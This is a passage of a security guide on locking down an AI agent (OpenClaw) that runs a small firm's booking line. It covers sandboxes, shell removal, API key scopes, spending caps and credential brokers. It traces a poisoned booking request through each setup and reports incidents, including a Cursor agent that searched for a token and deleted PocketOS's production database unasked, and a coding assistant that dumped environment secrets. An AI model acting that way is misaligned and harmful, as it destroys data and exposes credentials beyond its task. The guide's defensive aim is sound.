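Programs in a container can access only the files and connections the owner allows, but they share the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own operating system. *ClawLess* (2026) notes that hardware-enforced isolation, as in a virtual machine, gives stronger protection but prevents an agent from doing tasks that involve the host computer. For instance, an agent confined this way might be unable to open the firm's accounting program.

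When the owner switches on OpenClaw's sandbox, the sandbox uses a container by default. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that the main program stays on the host while commands and file tools run inside the container. Unless the owner changes the settings, the container has no network connection, cannot see the agent's usual working folder, and does not inherit the host's environment variables, which often hold keys. A harmful command can then damage only the container's contents.

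The same settings interfere with legitimate work. Without a network connection, the agent can't download and install a program it needs for a task. Some skills need software that the standard container lacks, so someone has to add it. Docker, whose container software OpenClaw uses, had to write a bridge script of about 20 lines to connect OpenClaw, running in a Docker sandbox, to a language model on the host computer. An owner without technical help would probably get stuck at a step like this.

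An owner can also leave gaps in a sandbox without noticing. OpenClaw has an intermediate setting that keeps the agent's main conversation outside the sandbox, so a firm that receives messages from strangers needs the setting that covers every conversation. A separate "elevated" mode is designed to run commands on the host. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if a skill can reach an unrestricted shell or a helper program outside it.

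If the owner passes the platform key into the container so that a skill can use it, every other command run there can read the key too. A credential broker avoids this by holding the keys outside the container.

### Read-only folders and permitted commands

The owner can make a folder read-only inside a sandbox. The example firm might share its suppliers' price lists this way, so that an agent following a poisoned instruction cannot delete them or change a price. The agent can still read the lists and pass on their contents. It also needs a second, writable folder for the spreadsheets it creates. OpenClaw blocks the sharing of several folders where programs commonly store credentials, but an owner who keeps keys in an ordinary documents folder can't rely on that safeguard.

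A list of permitted commands restricts which programs the agent may start. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) describes a check in which a command runs only if the agent's general policy and the list both allow it and, where the owner requires it, a person approves. The list offers much less protection if it includes a general-purpose program such as Python, which can run almost any script.

Whoever writes the list has to know which commands the firm's tasks use. A task that needs a command that isn't on the list stops until a person responds, which may be hours later if the request came in at night.

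### Replacing the shell with fixed functions

Removing the shell stops all these commands and leaves no list to maintain. Booking work doesn't need a shell. OpenClaw's permissions page includes a ready-made configuration for an agent that deals with the public. This configuration keeps messaging on but turns off shell commands, file access, the browser and scheduled jobs.

Before copying the configuration, the owner should change it to deny the two tools that let the agent start or message other agent sessions. The configuration allows both, although the same page advises denying them to an agent that handles untrusted content. If the firm runs a second agent with a shell, a poisoned instruction could reach it through these tools.

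Many add-ons will stop working without a shell. Xiong and Zhang found signs of shell use in 58 percent of the skills whose text they could analyse. Their method looked for patterns in the text, such as a block of commands, so some of those skills may work without a shell.

The firm can replace recurring shell tasks with fixed functions. For example, a contractor could write a function that converts a price list by taking the name of one file in the suppliers' folder and saving a spreadsheet in another folder. The code must check the file name and must not paste the model's text into a shell command, because that would give the agent a shell again. Each function takes paid time to write and test, so for a task that comes up twice a year, it is cheaper to have someone in the office do it.

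### Flaws in OpenClaw's own restrictions

Sandboxes and command lists are software and can have flaws too. In May 2026 researchers disclosed flaws affecting both in OpenClaw. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes four flaws, including one that allowed an escape from the sandbox, and rates the most serious 9.6 out of 10. According to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*, an attacker who combined them could steal data and gain lasting control of the host computer. OpenClaw had fixed all four in version 2026.4.22, about three weeks before the disclosure, so firms that had installed the update were already protected.

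Earlier in the year, researchers had also found that OpenClaw passed sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, so the isolation depended entirely on Docker's defaults (*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, 2026). The developers have since added checks. OpenClaw's documentation describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

These flaws are a reason to install updates promptly and to combine restrictions, for example by running the sandbox on a computer that holds nothing else of value. Even a flawed sandbox is worth using, because without one an attacker who controls the agent can reach the rest of the computer directly. Ross McKerchar, the chief information security officer at Sophos, sets a stricter standard in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, arguing that OpenClaw can run "safely" only in a disposable sandbox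 with no access to sensitive data. A dispatch agent cannot fully meet that standard because it needs customers' names and addresses, but it can work without access to the rest of the office computer.

### The poisoned booking request with and without a shell

Suppose the model follows the poisoned booking request in each of three arrangements. In all three, the agent reaches the field service platform and the text-messaging service through separate tools that run outside the sandbox. The sandbox has no network connection and no access to the key file or the office folders. In the last arrangement, the owner has also turned off the file tools, the browser and scheduled jobs.

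| What the request tries to do | Shell on the office computer | Shell in a sandbox | No shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file with the five keys | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Upload the customer list with a command | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Install a program that stays | Succeeds | Stays in the container, with no connection, until someone rebuilds it | Fails |
| Delete invoices from the office computer | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
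| Look up customers on the platform | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Text customers' details to a stranger | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Make a false booking | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Confining or removing the shell prevents theft of the keys and lasting damage to the office computer, but not misuse of the tools the agent needs for dispatch. Even without a shell, the agent could look up customers and send their addresses and entry codes in ordinary text messages.

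Narrower functions can reduce that leak. A lookup function could return only the record, out of all 3,000, that matches the sender's phone number. The runtime would take that number from the text-messaging service, so the model could not choose it. Anyone can type another customer's number into the web form, so the function should also leave out the entry code, which the technician can see in the platform's own app. A confirmation function could send texts only to the number already on the booking. A poisoned request would then expose at most one customer's address and no entry code. But the platform key behind these functions would still permit a search of every record, and anyone who obtained the key could bypass the functions.

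## What each API key permits, and how to narrow it

A valid API key works as well for an agent or a thief as for its owner. In April 2026, an agent deleted a customer's database at Railway, a company that hosts websites and databases. The API handled the request just as it would have handled one from the customer's own engineers, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

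The owner therefore has to build the restrictions into the key. These can limit which actions the key permits, which records it covers, how long it works and how much it can spend.

### Four limits on a key

A limit on actions would let the example firm's payments key create payment links and check payments, but not issue refunds. A limit on records could restrict the calendar key to the eight technicians' calendars and leave out the owner's private one. If a contractor needs an afternoon to repair the firm's website, a limit on duration makes the contractor's key stop working that evening. A limit on amount might keep the model provider's bill to $250 a month.

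One limit on a key rarely makes up for the lack of another. A read-only key to the field service platform doesn't allow cancelling a job, but it does allow copying 3,000 addresses and entry codes. A key that expires after an hour still leaves enough time to delete a database, which takes seconds.

### Narrower keys for the example firm

The table covers the firm's five keys and a sixth that the agent was never meant to have. In this example, the sixth is a hosting key that the contractor who built the firm's booking website left on the office computer after publishing the site from there.

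| Key | Worst use of a full key | Narrower option | What the narrower key still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field service platform (Jobber, ServiceTitan) | Copying every customer record; cancelling jobs; altering invoices | Separate read and write permissions for each type of record | Looking up any customer |
| Calendar (Google Calendar) | Reading, changing or deleting every event; sharing calendars with strangers | Permission to see only when people are free or busy | Learning when technicians are out |
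| Text messaging (Twilio) | Texting anyone in the firm's name; reading past messages | A restricted key that can only send messages | Texting anyone in the firm's name |
| Payments (Stripe) | Refunding past payments; copying customers' payment histories | A restricted key set to "none", "read" or "write" for each type of record | Creating payment links; seeing who has paid |
| Hosting (Railway) | Deleting every website and database in the account | A token for one environment of one project | Changing or deleting what is in that environment |
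| Model provider (Google Gemini) | Running models at the firm's expense | A separate project with a monthly spending cap | Spending up to the cap and slightly beyond it |

Jobber and ServiceTitan divide permissions by type of record, not by customer, so a key that can find one customer can find all 3,000. The firm can keep entry codes outside the platform, for instance in a password manager the technicians share, so that a thief with the key would gain less. The technicians then have to open a second app at some doors.

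On both platforms, a developer registers the connection with the vendor and selects its permissions, and the firm then approves it. The owner of a small firm will usually leave the selection to a contractor. The owner can narrow the agent's access by asking the contractor for the list of permissions and crossing out any that the agent's tasks don't require.

The calendar key is the easiest to narrow because the agent only checks technicians' hours and days off. Most of Google's calendar permissions apply to every calendar the account can open. To limit which calendars the agent can open, the owner can create a separate Google account for it and share only the technicians' calendars with that account.

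Text messaging keys are harder to narrow because the one action the agent needs, sending texts, is also the one a criminal would want. A restricted key keeps past messages private, but anyone who holds it can still text customers as the firm. The firm can limit the cost by paying in advance and turning off automatic top-ups. This protects customers less than it protects the firm's money, because at an assumed price of 1.5 cents a text, a $50 balance still buys about 3,300 messages, enough to send every customer a fake payment request.

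### When a service has no narrow key

Some services, such as the hosted database Prisma Postgres, offer no suitable restriction. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with the text string that opens such a database can read and change all of it, because the owner can't make the string read-only or limit it to certain tables. Creating a new string doesn't disable the old one.

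Railway's tokens (its term for API keys) can be limited to certain resources but not to certain actions. Railway's *Public API* lists an account token, which can access everything the user can, a workspace token for one team's resources, and a project token for a single environment, such as the live website or a test copy. It lists no token that can only read data or only manage web addresses.

The owner can often work around this gap if the service gives users different roles. In a forum thread started by Railway customer mariocodesforfun, someone asked about read-only access and was told that a token should inherit the access of the user who creates it. The owner can therefore invite a second user with a lower role and create the agent's token from that user's account. Another customer later wrote in the thread that a true read-only token would give some peace of mind when working with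 AI agents.

Railway offers finer control when an application connects through OAuth, a standard way for a user to log in and approve a list of permissions. Railway's guide for agents describes three access levels (viewer, member and admin) and a consent screen where the user picks which projects to share. An agent that only needs to check whether the booking site is running could have viewer access to that site's project alone.

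If a service has neither restricted keys nor lower roles, the firm can keep the key away from the agent and have a person do the task, or it can place a credential broker between the agent and the service to pass on only approved requests.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a key meant for managing web addresses to delete the live data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

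The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they reach customers. When a login credential there did not match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage area on Railway's servers, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

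The agent needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it in a single command to Railway's API, which deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production data, the live records that customers depended on, and Crane found that the backups were gone too. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

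On Saturday morning, people arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them because every reservation and customer sign-up from the previous three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe went on billing some of PocketOS's newest clients, even though they no longer had an account in the restored database.

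More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it had recovered it by Monday, 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement that day and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. By this account, the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on the dashboard, the website where customers manage their accounts.

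The agent at PocketOS made its mistake without an attack by an outsider or a malicious instruction in any message. A key that could not delete storage would have stopped that mistake, just as it would have stopped an attacker. The example firm's forgotten hosting key creates the same danger, because an agent with a shell can search the office computer for credentials when a task goes wrong.

### How broad the token was

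Crane says that PocketOS did not know the token could delete anything and would never have stored it had it known, and that Railway's setup screen gave no warning. Crane also claims that Railway's tokens could not be limited by action, environment or resource, so each one gave full control.

Railway disputes part of this. According to Abdelwahab, tokens limited to a single workspace or project already existed, but PocketOS had a token with access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

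Crane's complaint about actions is better supported. A project token for the staging environment could not have touched the live data. But if the token had to manage the live service's domains, it would have needed access to the production environment, and none of the token types that Railway lists permits domain changes without also permitting deletions. Even the narrowest suitable token might therefore not have saved the database.

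### What Railway changed

Railway already let customers restore volumes within 48 hours of deleting them in the dashboard, but its API erased volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that API deletions now had the same 48-hour delay. The company also delayed the deletion of the backups and said it would review how customers choose a token's access.

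Railway knew of the danger before PocketOS's loss. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, reports that a customer trying to repair a faulty database deleted the wrong volume with the same API command on 13 April. This was eleven days before an agent deleted PocketOS's volume on its own initiative. A Railway employee replied to the post that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

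The delay gives a customer two days to notice and reverse a mistake, but it does not reduce what any token permits. An account token in a forgotten file can still be used to take every database in the account offline until someone restores them.

### Who was at fault

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were built into the design. PocketOS had been running what Crane considered the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules in the project's settings. Cursor claimed in its documentation that its guardrails could stop destructive commands. Crane thought such written rules were only advisory, and that the services carrying out a model's requests had to enforce them.

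The Daily WTF, a website about programming disasters, blamed PocketOS. It pointed out that Cursor promises in its documentation to block unsafe operations only for its own tools. For other companies' tools, Cursor asks for human approval before each action, and users can switch that off. The site also dismissed the agent's written "confession", in which the model listed the rules it had broken, arguing that a model will confess to anything if asked in the right way. The confession shows that the model could describe its instructions afterwards, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

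PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes Crane accepting part of the blame in a reply to a critic: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered.

Any one of three companies could have prevented the loss. Railway could have delayed the deletion, Cursor could have blocked the command, and PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine. A small firm has no say over the first two safeguards, but it can decide which keys exist and what they permit. Before storing a key, it can ask the service in writing whether that key can delete data.

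### Expiry

The PocketOS token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent found it. Expiry dates are most useful against forgotten keys like this one. If Crane's token had expired once the domains were set up, the agent could not have used it.

Expiry protects less against someone who steals a key while it is in use. Many services therefore issue a short-lived access token, which the program sends with each request, and a refresh token, which it uses to get the next access token. Railway's OAuth access tokens last one hour, so a thief who copies only the access token loses access within the hour, but one who also copies the refresh token can keep renewing access until the owner withdraws permission. A program that runs overnight without a person logging in needs a refresh token, so the example firm's agent would typically hold both.

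Revoking access does not always take effect immediately. On Railway, an ordinary API token stops working as soon as it is deleted. When a user revokes an OAuth connection, the refresh token also stops working immediately, but an access token already issued can remain valid for up to an hour.

For the example firm, the simplest rule is to give every temporary job its own key with an expiry date. If the service has no expiry setting, the owner can put a deletion date in the office calendar when issuing the key.

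### The $82,000 Gemini bill

A usage limit is the most important restriction on a language-model key, because each request costs money and a thief can send requests very quickly. In February 2026, a thief used a small Mexican software company's key to run Google's Gemini models. The charges reached $82,314.44 in roughly two days, while the company normally spent about $180 a month, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

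The thief's $82,314 in charges over 48 hours came to about $1,715 an hour, nearly 7,000 times the company's usual rate of around 25 cents an hour. The developers said they knew of no obvious mistake they had made and noticed the theft only after the surge. They deleted the exposed keys, turned off Gemini access and asked Google for relief. A Google representative answered that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials, and by early March Google had not reduced the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reported that paying it would bankrupt the company.

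Criminals look for model keys in particular because they can resell the access. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, concluded that the attackers who broke into Railway in October wanted to steal its customers' AI keys and sell them. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* put the unauthorised use of the stolen keys at roughly that sum. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, a stolen model key is worth money immediately, whereas a thief who wants to mine cryptocurrency on a stolen cloud account first has to set up machines and avoid detection.

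### What a hard cap would have left

A hard cap is a spending limit at which the provider stops accepting requests. The Mexican company could not have set one in February. According to PPC Land, developers had worked for years without hard limits on Google's AI services. Google introduced hard monthly caps for individual projects on 16 March, about a month after the theft (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*).

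Such a cap does not act instantly. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Feature Request*, complains of a delay of about ten minutes before the service pauses requests. If C is the cap, r the thief's spending per hour and d the delay in hours, the largest possible bill for the month is about

C + r × d.

At $1,715 an hour, the thief would have reached a $250 cap in under nine minutes and spent another $286 during the ten-minute delay, for a total of $536. The company would still have paid three times its normal bill, but it would have avoided more than 99 percent of the charges.

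The delay costs more when a thief runs up charges faster. Another forum post, *Google AI Studio API key compromised*, describes charges of about 830,000 rupees, roughly $9,000, in under two hours. At that rate a ten-minute delay costs about $750, whatever the cap. *Feature Request* called such a delay an unacceptable risk for students and start-ups and asked for prepaid credit. Google's billing documentation now describes prepayment as a way into its paid tiers. A prepaid balance also caps spending, as long as the account does not refill it automatically.

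### Why an alert is weaker than a cap

An alert tells the owner about spending but doesn't stop it. How much the owner loses depends on how late the billing data arrives and how long the owner takes to respond. InfoQ reports that billing data at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can lag by up to 24 hours, and that AWS budget alerts rely on the delayed figures. If the Gemini thief had triggered an alert after 24 hours and the owner had slept for eight hours before reading it, the bill would have reached 32 hours × $1,715 per hour, or about $54,900.

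This lag affected a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took its keys and ran up $14,000 in a single day on Claude models. The agency's chatbot was built to use Haiku, a cheap model, but its keys permitted every available model. A limit on actions would have reduced the loss here too, because the thieves could have used only Haiku.

An agent can also overspend even if no one steals its key. In May an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan a hobbyists' network by a deadline. The agent rented five large servers, then repeated the order several times. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

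Providers have begun to offer faster alerts alongside spending caps. *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a system introduced in July that compares each day's costs with a project's history and warns of unusual changes before the final billing data is ready. An owner can use both and set the alert well below the cap, so that a person can look into rising costs while the agent is still working.

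### Setting a cap for a dispatch agent

A spending cap limits how much the firm can lose, but reaching it can shut down the booking line. If the example firm normally pays $60 a month for its model, it might reach a $70 cap during the first cold week of winter, when customers with broken boilers send more messages than usual. A $200 cap leaves room for a busy month, and the firm could survive losing that amount. The owner should put the agent's key in its own project so that the firm's other work with the same provider doesn't use up the allowance.

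Spending caps can also block requests when usage is below the limit. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user reported that the service had refused requests for 15 hours although the project had used less than half of its limit.

Each cap also covers only one provider. Torii, which sells software for managing subscriptions, points out that Google can limit a customer's Gemini spending but cannot see what they spend on Claude. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. An owner who set a limit last year should check that it still exists.

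Anyone who can write to the agent can deliberately use up its allowance by sending hundreds of long messages through the booking form. The cap limits the cost, but once it is reached, the agent stops answering real customers. The example firm needs a fallback that does not depend on the model, such as a fixed rule that forwards every unanswered message to the phone of whoever is on call.

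## How keys leak, and how to keep them out of the agent's reach

Narrow scopes and spending caps limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. The owner can also make the key harder to steal, mainly by keeping it out of any text the agent reads or writes.

### From one pasted key to many copies

Suppose the owner of the example firm pastes the key to the text-messaging service into the chat with the agent and adds "use this for confirmations". This is an easy mistake to make when people configure software by chatting with it. The chat app keeps the message in its history. The runtime also saves the message and sends it to the model provider with every model call in the rest of the conversation, which could be 40 times in one morning.

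The agent makes more copies of the key as it works. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages among places where a pasted key can end up. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a product that keeps keys away from agents, but this copying follows from how agents ordinarily work. The example firm's agent might save the key in a note about how to send texts. It might also write the key into a reminder script and log the command that runs the script.

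If a request fails, the error message may repeat the request, including the key. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents feed error messages and logs back to the model so it can correct its work. That feedback puts the key back into the conversation, even if the owner has deleted the original message. Once someone has pasted a key into a chat, the safe course is to replace it.

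A key in a settings file is less exposed at first, because the model doesn't see it until the agent reads the file. But an agent may look for the key even if no attacker prompts it to. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its settings file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the PC's variables (apparently environment variables, the named values that an operating system passes to programs), exposing passwords for live systems and access tokens for HR software. The assistant had also read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

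The story relies partly on the assistant's own admission, which, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", is weak evidence of its reasons. This kind of leak is easy to reproduce because a single shell command prints every environment variable and the runtime passes the output to the model.

### Copies that become public

Some copies end up on the open internet. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval before it runs a shell command. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), if the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again," the program saves the command in a settings file in the project folder, often word for word and with any key it contains. A developer who publishes the folder on GitHub, a site for sharing code, may publish the key too.

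The security firm Apiiro found such keys in the settings files, older versions of published folders and saved chat transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public projects. It also says another firm, GitGuardian, found 31,088 secrets, of which 5,343 still worked when found.

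People leaked keys in published code long before agents could contribute to the problem. Kenney and colleagues note that GitGuardian counted nearly 23.8 million secrets in public code changes made during 2024. Leaks involving agents matter to the example firm because its contractor might use Claude Code to build the booking website. The owner can ask the contractor to keep the settings file out of anything published. Deleting the file later is not enough, because the project's history keeps the old version.

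A key pasted into a chatbot can also become public. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 petabytes of AI training data for secrets* describes a working AWS key that belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. Truffle Security found about 18 copies of that data online.

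Thieves can use an exposed key within seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that held files of fake AWS keys. One operator took 53 of these keys in six days and tried to run an AI model with each one within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator's script requested AI tools' settings files by name, such as ".claude.json". An owner can't react in ten seconds, so any limit on a key has to be in place before the key leaks.

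### Two million planted secrets

A key in a prompt also passes through the computers of every company that handles the request. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, tested what happens to secrets there. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services.

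Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that the team put each fake secret into a single prompt and sent that prompt to a single provider. The secrets included AWS keys for empty accounts, passwords and unique web links. If anyone later tried to use a secret, the team could tell which prompt had leaked and which provider had received it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the team found attackers had broken into at least three companies that run models for customers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 planted AWS keys. They tested some keys within hours and tried to add their own users to the accounts. Faisal reports that someone first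 used one key the day after the team planted it and was still using it three weeks later.

Two hundred keys is small compared with two million prompts, so the test does not suggest that a typical prompt leaks. But the thefts came in clusters, and during those periods no prompt sent to the affected provider was safe. A firm's risk therefore depends heavily on which companies process its prompts.

A router adds to the number of companies that can read a prompt, because every company along the way decrypts it. OpenRouter, for example, accepts requests through one account and forwards them to many providers. Moore's team also found marketplaces where resellers could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging.

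After the research appeared, OpenRouter removed three providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company withdrew 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models) from its "Zero Data Retention" list, some as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Zero Data Retention means that a provider does not routinely store prompts and replies, but it is little help against an intruder who copies prompts as they arrive, as Moore pointed out.

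Private links need the same care as keys. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the anoni.net community, reports that the AI developer MiniMax admitted collecting links from some forwarded prompts and automatically opening some of them. MiniMax attributed this to its security monitoring and said it had found no other disclosure to outsiders. If the example firm keeps its invoices in a shared folder that opens without a login, anyone who gets the link can read them.

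Dragos advises customers to choose their providers themselves and avoid resale marketplaces. The small business could also run a model in its own office, but the cheapest complete machine among Dragos's examples costs $6,950, and some models that anyone can download resist injection poorly. Keeping keys out of prompts is much cheaper. Customers' details are harder to keep out because the agent needs them, which is another reason for a lookup function to omit the entry codes.

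### How METR lost a key

In March 2026, an attacker obtained an API key from METR, an AI safety research organisation, by asking an agent for it. METR (2026) published a report on the incident in August. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and managing them through a web dashboard. The server held a key to METR's general account for publicly available AI models.

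The researcher had deliberately made the dashboard reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. An AI had written much or all of the dashboard's code, which contained a flaw that made the login "fail open", meaning that a fault would let everybody in instead of keeping everybody out. The flaw turned off the login without warning, and for several days anyone who found the dashboard could use it.

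METR suspects that the attacker searched public records of newly registered websites for names connected with AI agents. The attacker then told an agent on the server to reveal its key, and added a login credential that gave lasting access to the server. Over three weeks, the attacker's use of AI models came to about $600,000 at commercial prices. METR did not have to pay because the model's developer had given it the credits.

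METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner:

- Its staff regularly ran very large tests and were used to strange error messages about usage limits, many of which did not reflect high usage.
- Its internal usage dashboard did not show every user the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding those limits.
- There was no bill to set a natural ceiling on use, and no way to put a spending limit on that kind of key.

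The first reason would not apply to the example firm, whose usual model bill is $60 a month. Even one day of such use would stand out if someone checked the account before the monthly bill arrived. The other two reasons could apply to any firm that never checks its usage page and has no cap.

When METR realised that the extra usage did not come from its own tests, it withdrew the researcher's access, shut down the server and replaced the keys stored there. Its security consultant found no sign that the attacker had compromised anything beyond the one key. METR has since tightened its rules on storing keys on outside machines, introduced a security review for public applications and added spending alerts where it can.

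METR had strong login requirements and monitoring, but the researcher had put the key on a personal server outside METR's main systems. A small firm can lose control of a key in the same way if a contractor copies it to a laptop or test server. The login flaw let the attacker reach the agent, but the key could leak that way only because the agent could read it.

### How a credential broker works

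A credential broker is a separate program that holds the keys and adds them to approved requests. The owner enters each key once, in the broker's own settings, along with the internet address of the service it belongs to. In the example firm, the broker would handle a booking like this:

1. The agent asks to create a booking on the field service platform. It names the service and supplies the booking details, but no key.
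2. The broker checks that the request is going to the address stored with the platform's key.
3. It adds the key and sends the request.
4. The platform checks the key, creates the booking and replies.
5. The broker passes the reply to the agent.

The model never receives the key, so it can't repeat the key to a stranger, save it in a note or write it into a script. The key also doesn't reach the model provider in a prompt.

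Without the second step, a poisoned instruction could make the agent name the platform but address the request to an attacker's server, and the broker would send the key there. The broker also needs to remove keys from its own logs and from any error message that repeats a request.

The agent's shell must not be able to open the broker's files, so the broker needs its own user account or, better, its own machine.

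### The Corvic experiment

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, the broker their company sells. On 27 September 2026, they ran test code that tried to find or misuse the keys from inside the product's sandbox, where an agent's code would normally run. All 16 probes gave the security result they had specified beforehand.

In one experiment, code in the sandbox requested account details from GitHub without supplying a key. GitHub accepted the request, which showed that the broker had added the key. Without this check, a sandbox with no internet connection could have passed many of the other tests. The researchers then found no keys in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials.

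They also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return a copy of whatever they receive. None of the copies contained a key. A request to OpenAI failed because it carried no key, so the broker had not sent the GitHub key to the wrong service.

The researchers' connection to FRED, an economic data service, failed. The broker put the key in the request's header, a section for technical information, but FRED expects it in the web address and rejected the request. The broker had kept the key safe, but a dispatch agent with the same fault could not make bookings until someone corrected the settings.

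The experiment is good evidence that the basic mechanism works, but it provides little evidence of how well the product would withstand a skilled attacker. Sixteen probes by the seller's own staff cannot establish a failure rate. Kenney and colleagues did not test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address or verify how the product encrypts its stored keys.

They also scored threats with and without a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. In their judgment, a broker lowers the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12 and a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are opinions rather than measurements, but the pattern makes sense because a broker hides a key without changing what the key permits.

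### Options for a small firm

A small firm can store its agent's keys in several ways.

| Arrangement | Can the agent's shell read the key? | Work for the firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text file or environment variables | Yes | Almost none | One command exposes every key |
| Password manager that the agent can unlock | Yes, once unlocked | Setting up the manager | Protects stored keys from other people, but not from the agent |
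| Fixed functions under a separate login | No, if the file permissions are correct | Paying a contractor to write and maintain each function | The agent can do only what the functions allow |
| Broker on a separate login or machine | No, if the file permissions are correct | Installing it, then entering each key and address | The firm has to update and secure another program |
| Hosted broker run by a vendor | No | Connecting each account; usually a subscription | The vendor holds the keys of many customers |

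Fixed functions that run under a separate login are probably the best choice for the example firm. The booking, lookup and confirmation functions that replace the shell can each hold the key they need, so the firm gets the main benefit of a broker without buying another product. The agent must be able to call the functions but not open or change their files.

A firm that connects many services, or has no contractor to write functions, may do better with a hosted broker, but it must then trust the vendor with all its keys. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which detected unauthorised access to customers' stored secrets in 2024 and advised affected users to replace them. The attackers who broke into Railway in October 2026 also sought stored keys.

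A firm that runs its own broker should have it accept requests only from the agent's computer. Some brokers also hold the key to the language model and forward the agent's requests to the provider. If such a broker accepts connections from anywhere, an outsider can run models at the firm's expense without seeing the key. mbgsec quotes a report that two internet addresses searching for misconfigured brokers of this kind generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days, starting in late December 2025.

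After setting up any of these arrangements, the contractor can repeat parts of the Corvic test from the agent's own login by printing the environment variables, trying to open the key file and sending a request through the broker to an echo service. If a key shows up in any of the results, the agent can get it too.

### The poisoned booking request with a broker

Suppose the owner of the example firm has moved all five keys to a broker on a separate machine, but the agent still has its shell and open internet connection. The model then follows instructions in a poisoned booking request. An instruction to read the key file fails because the file is no longer on the office computer. An instruction to send a platform request to the attacker's server also fails, because the broker uses the platform key only for requests to the platform's address.

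The model then requests the customer list from the real platform. The destination is correct, so the broker adds the key and returns 3,000 records with their entry codes. The agent can then upload the records to the attacker's server through the open internet connection without needing a key.

The broker prevents theft of the key, but an attacker can still misuse the key's access through the agent. The attack is easier to end, however, because the attacker never holds the key and loses access to the platform when the owner disconnects the agent.

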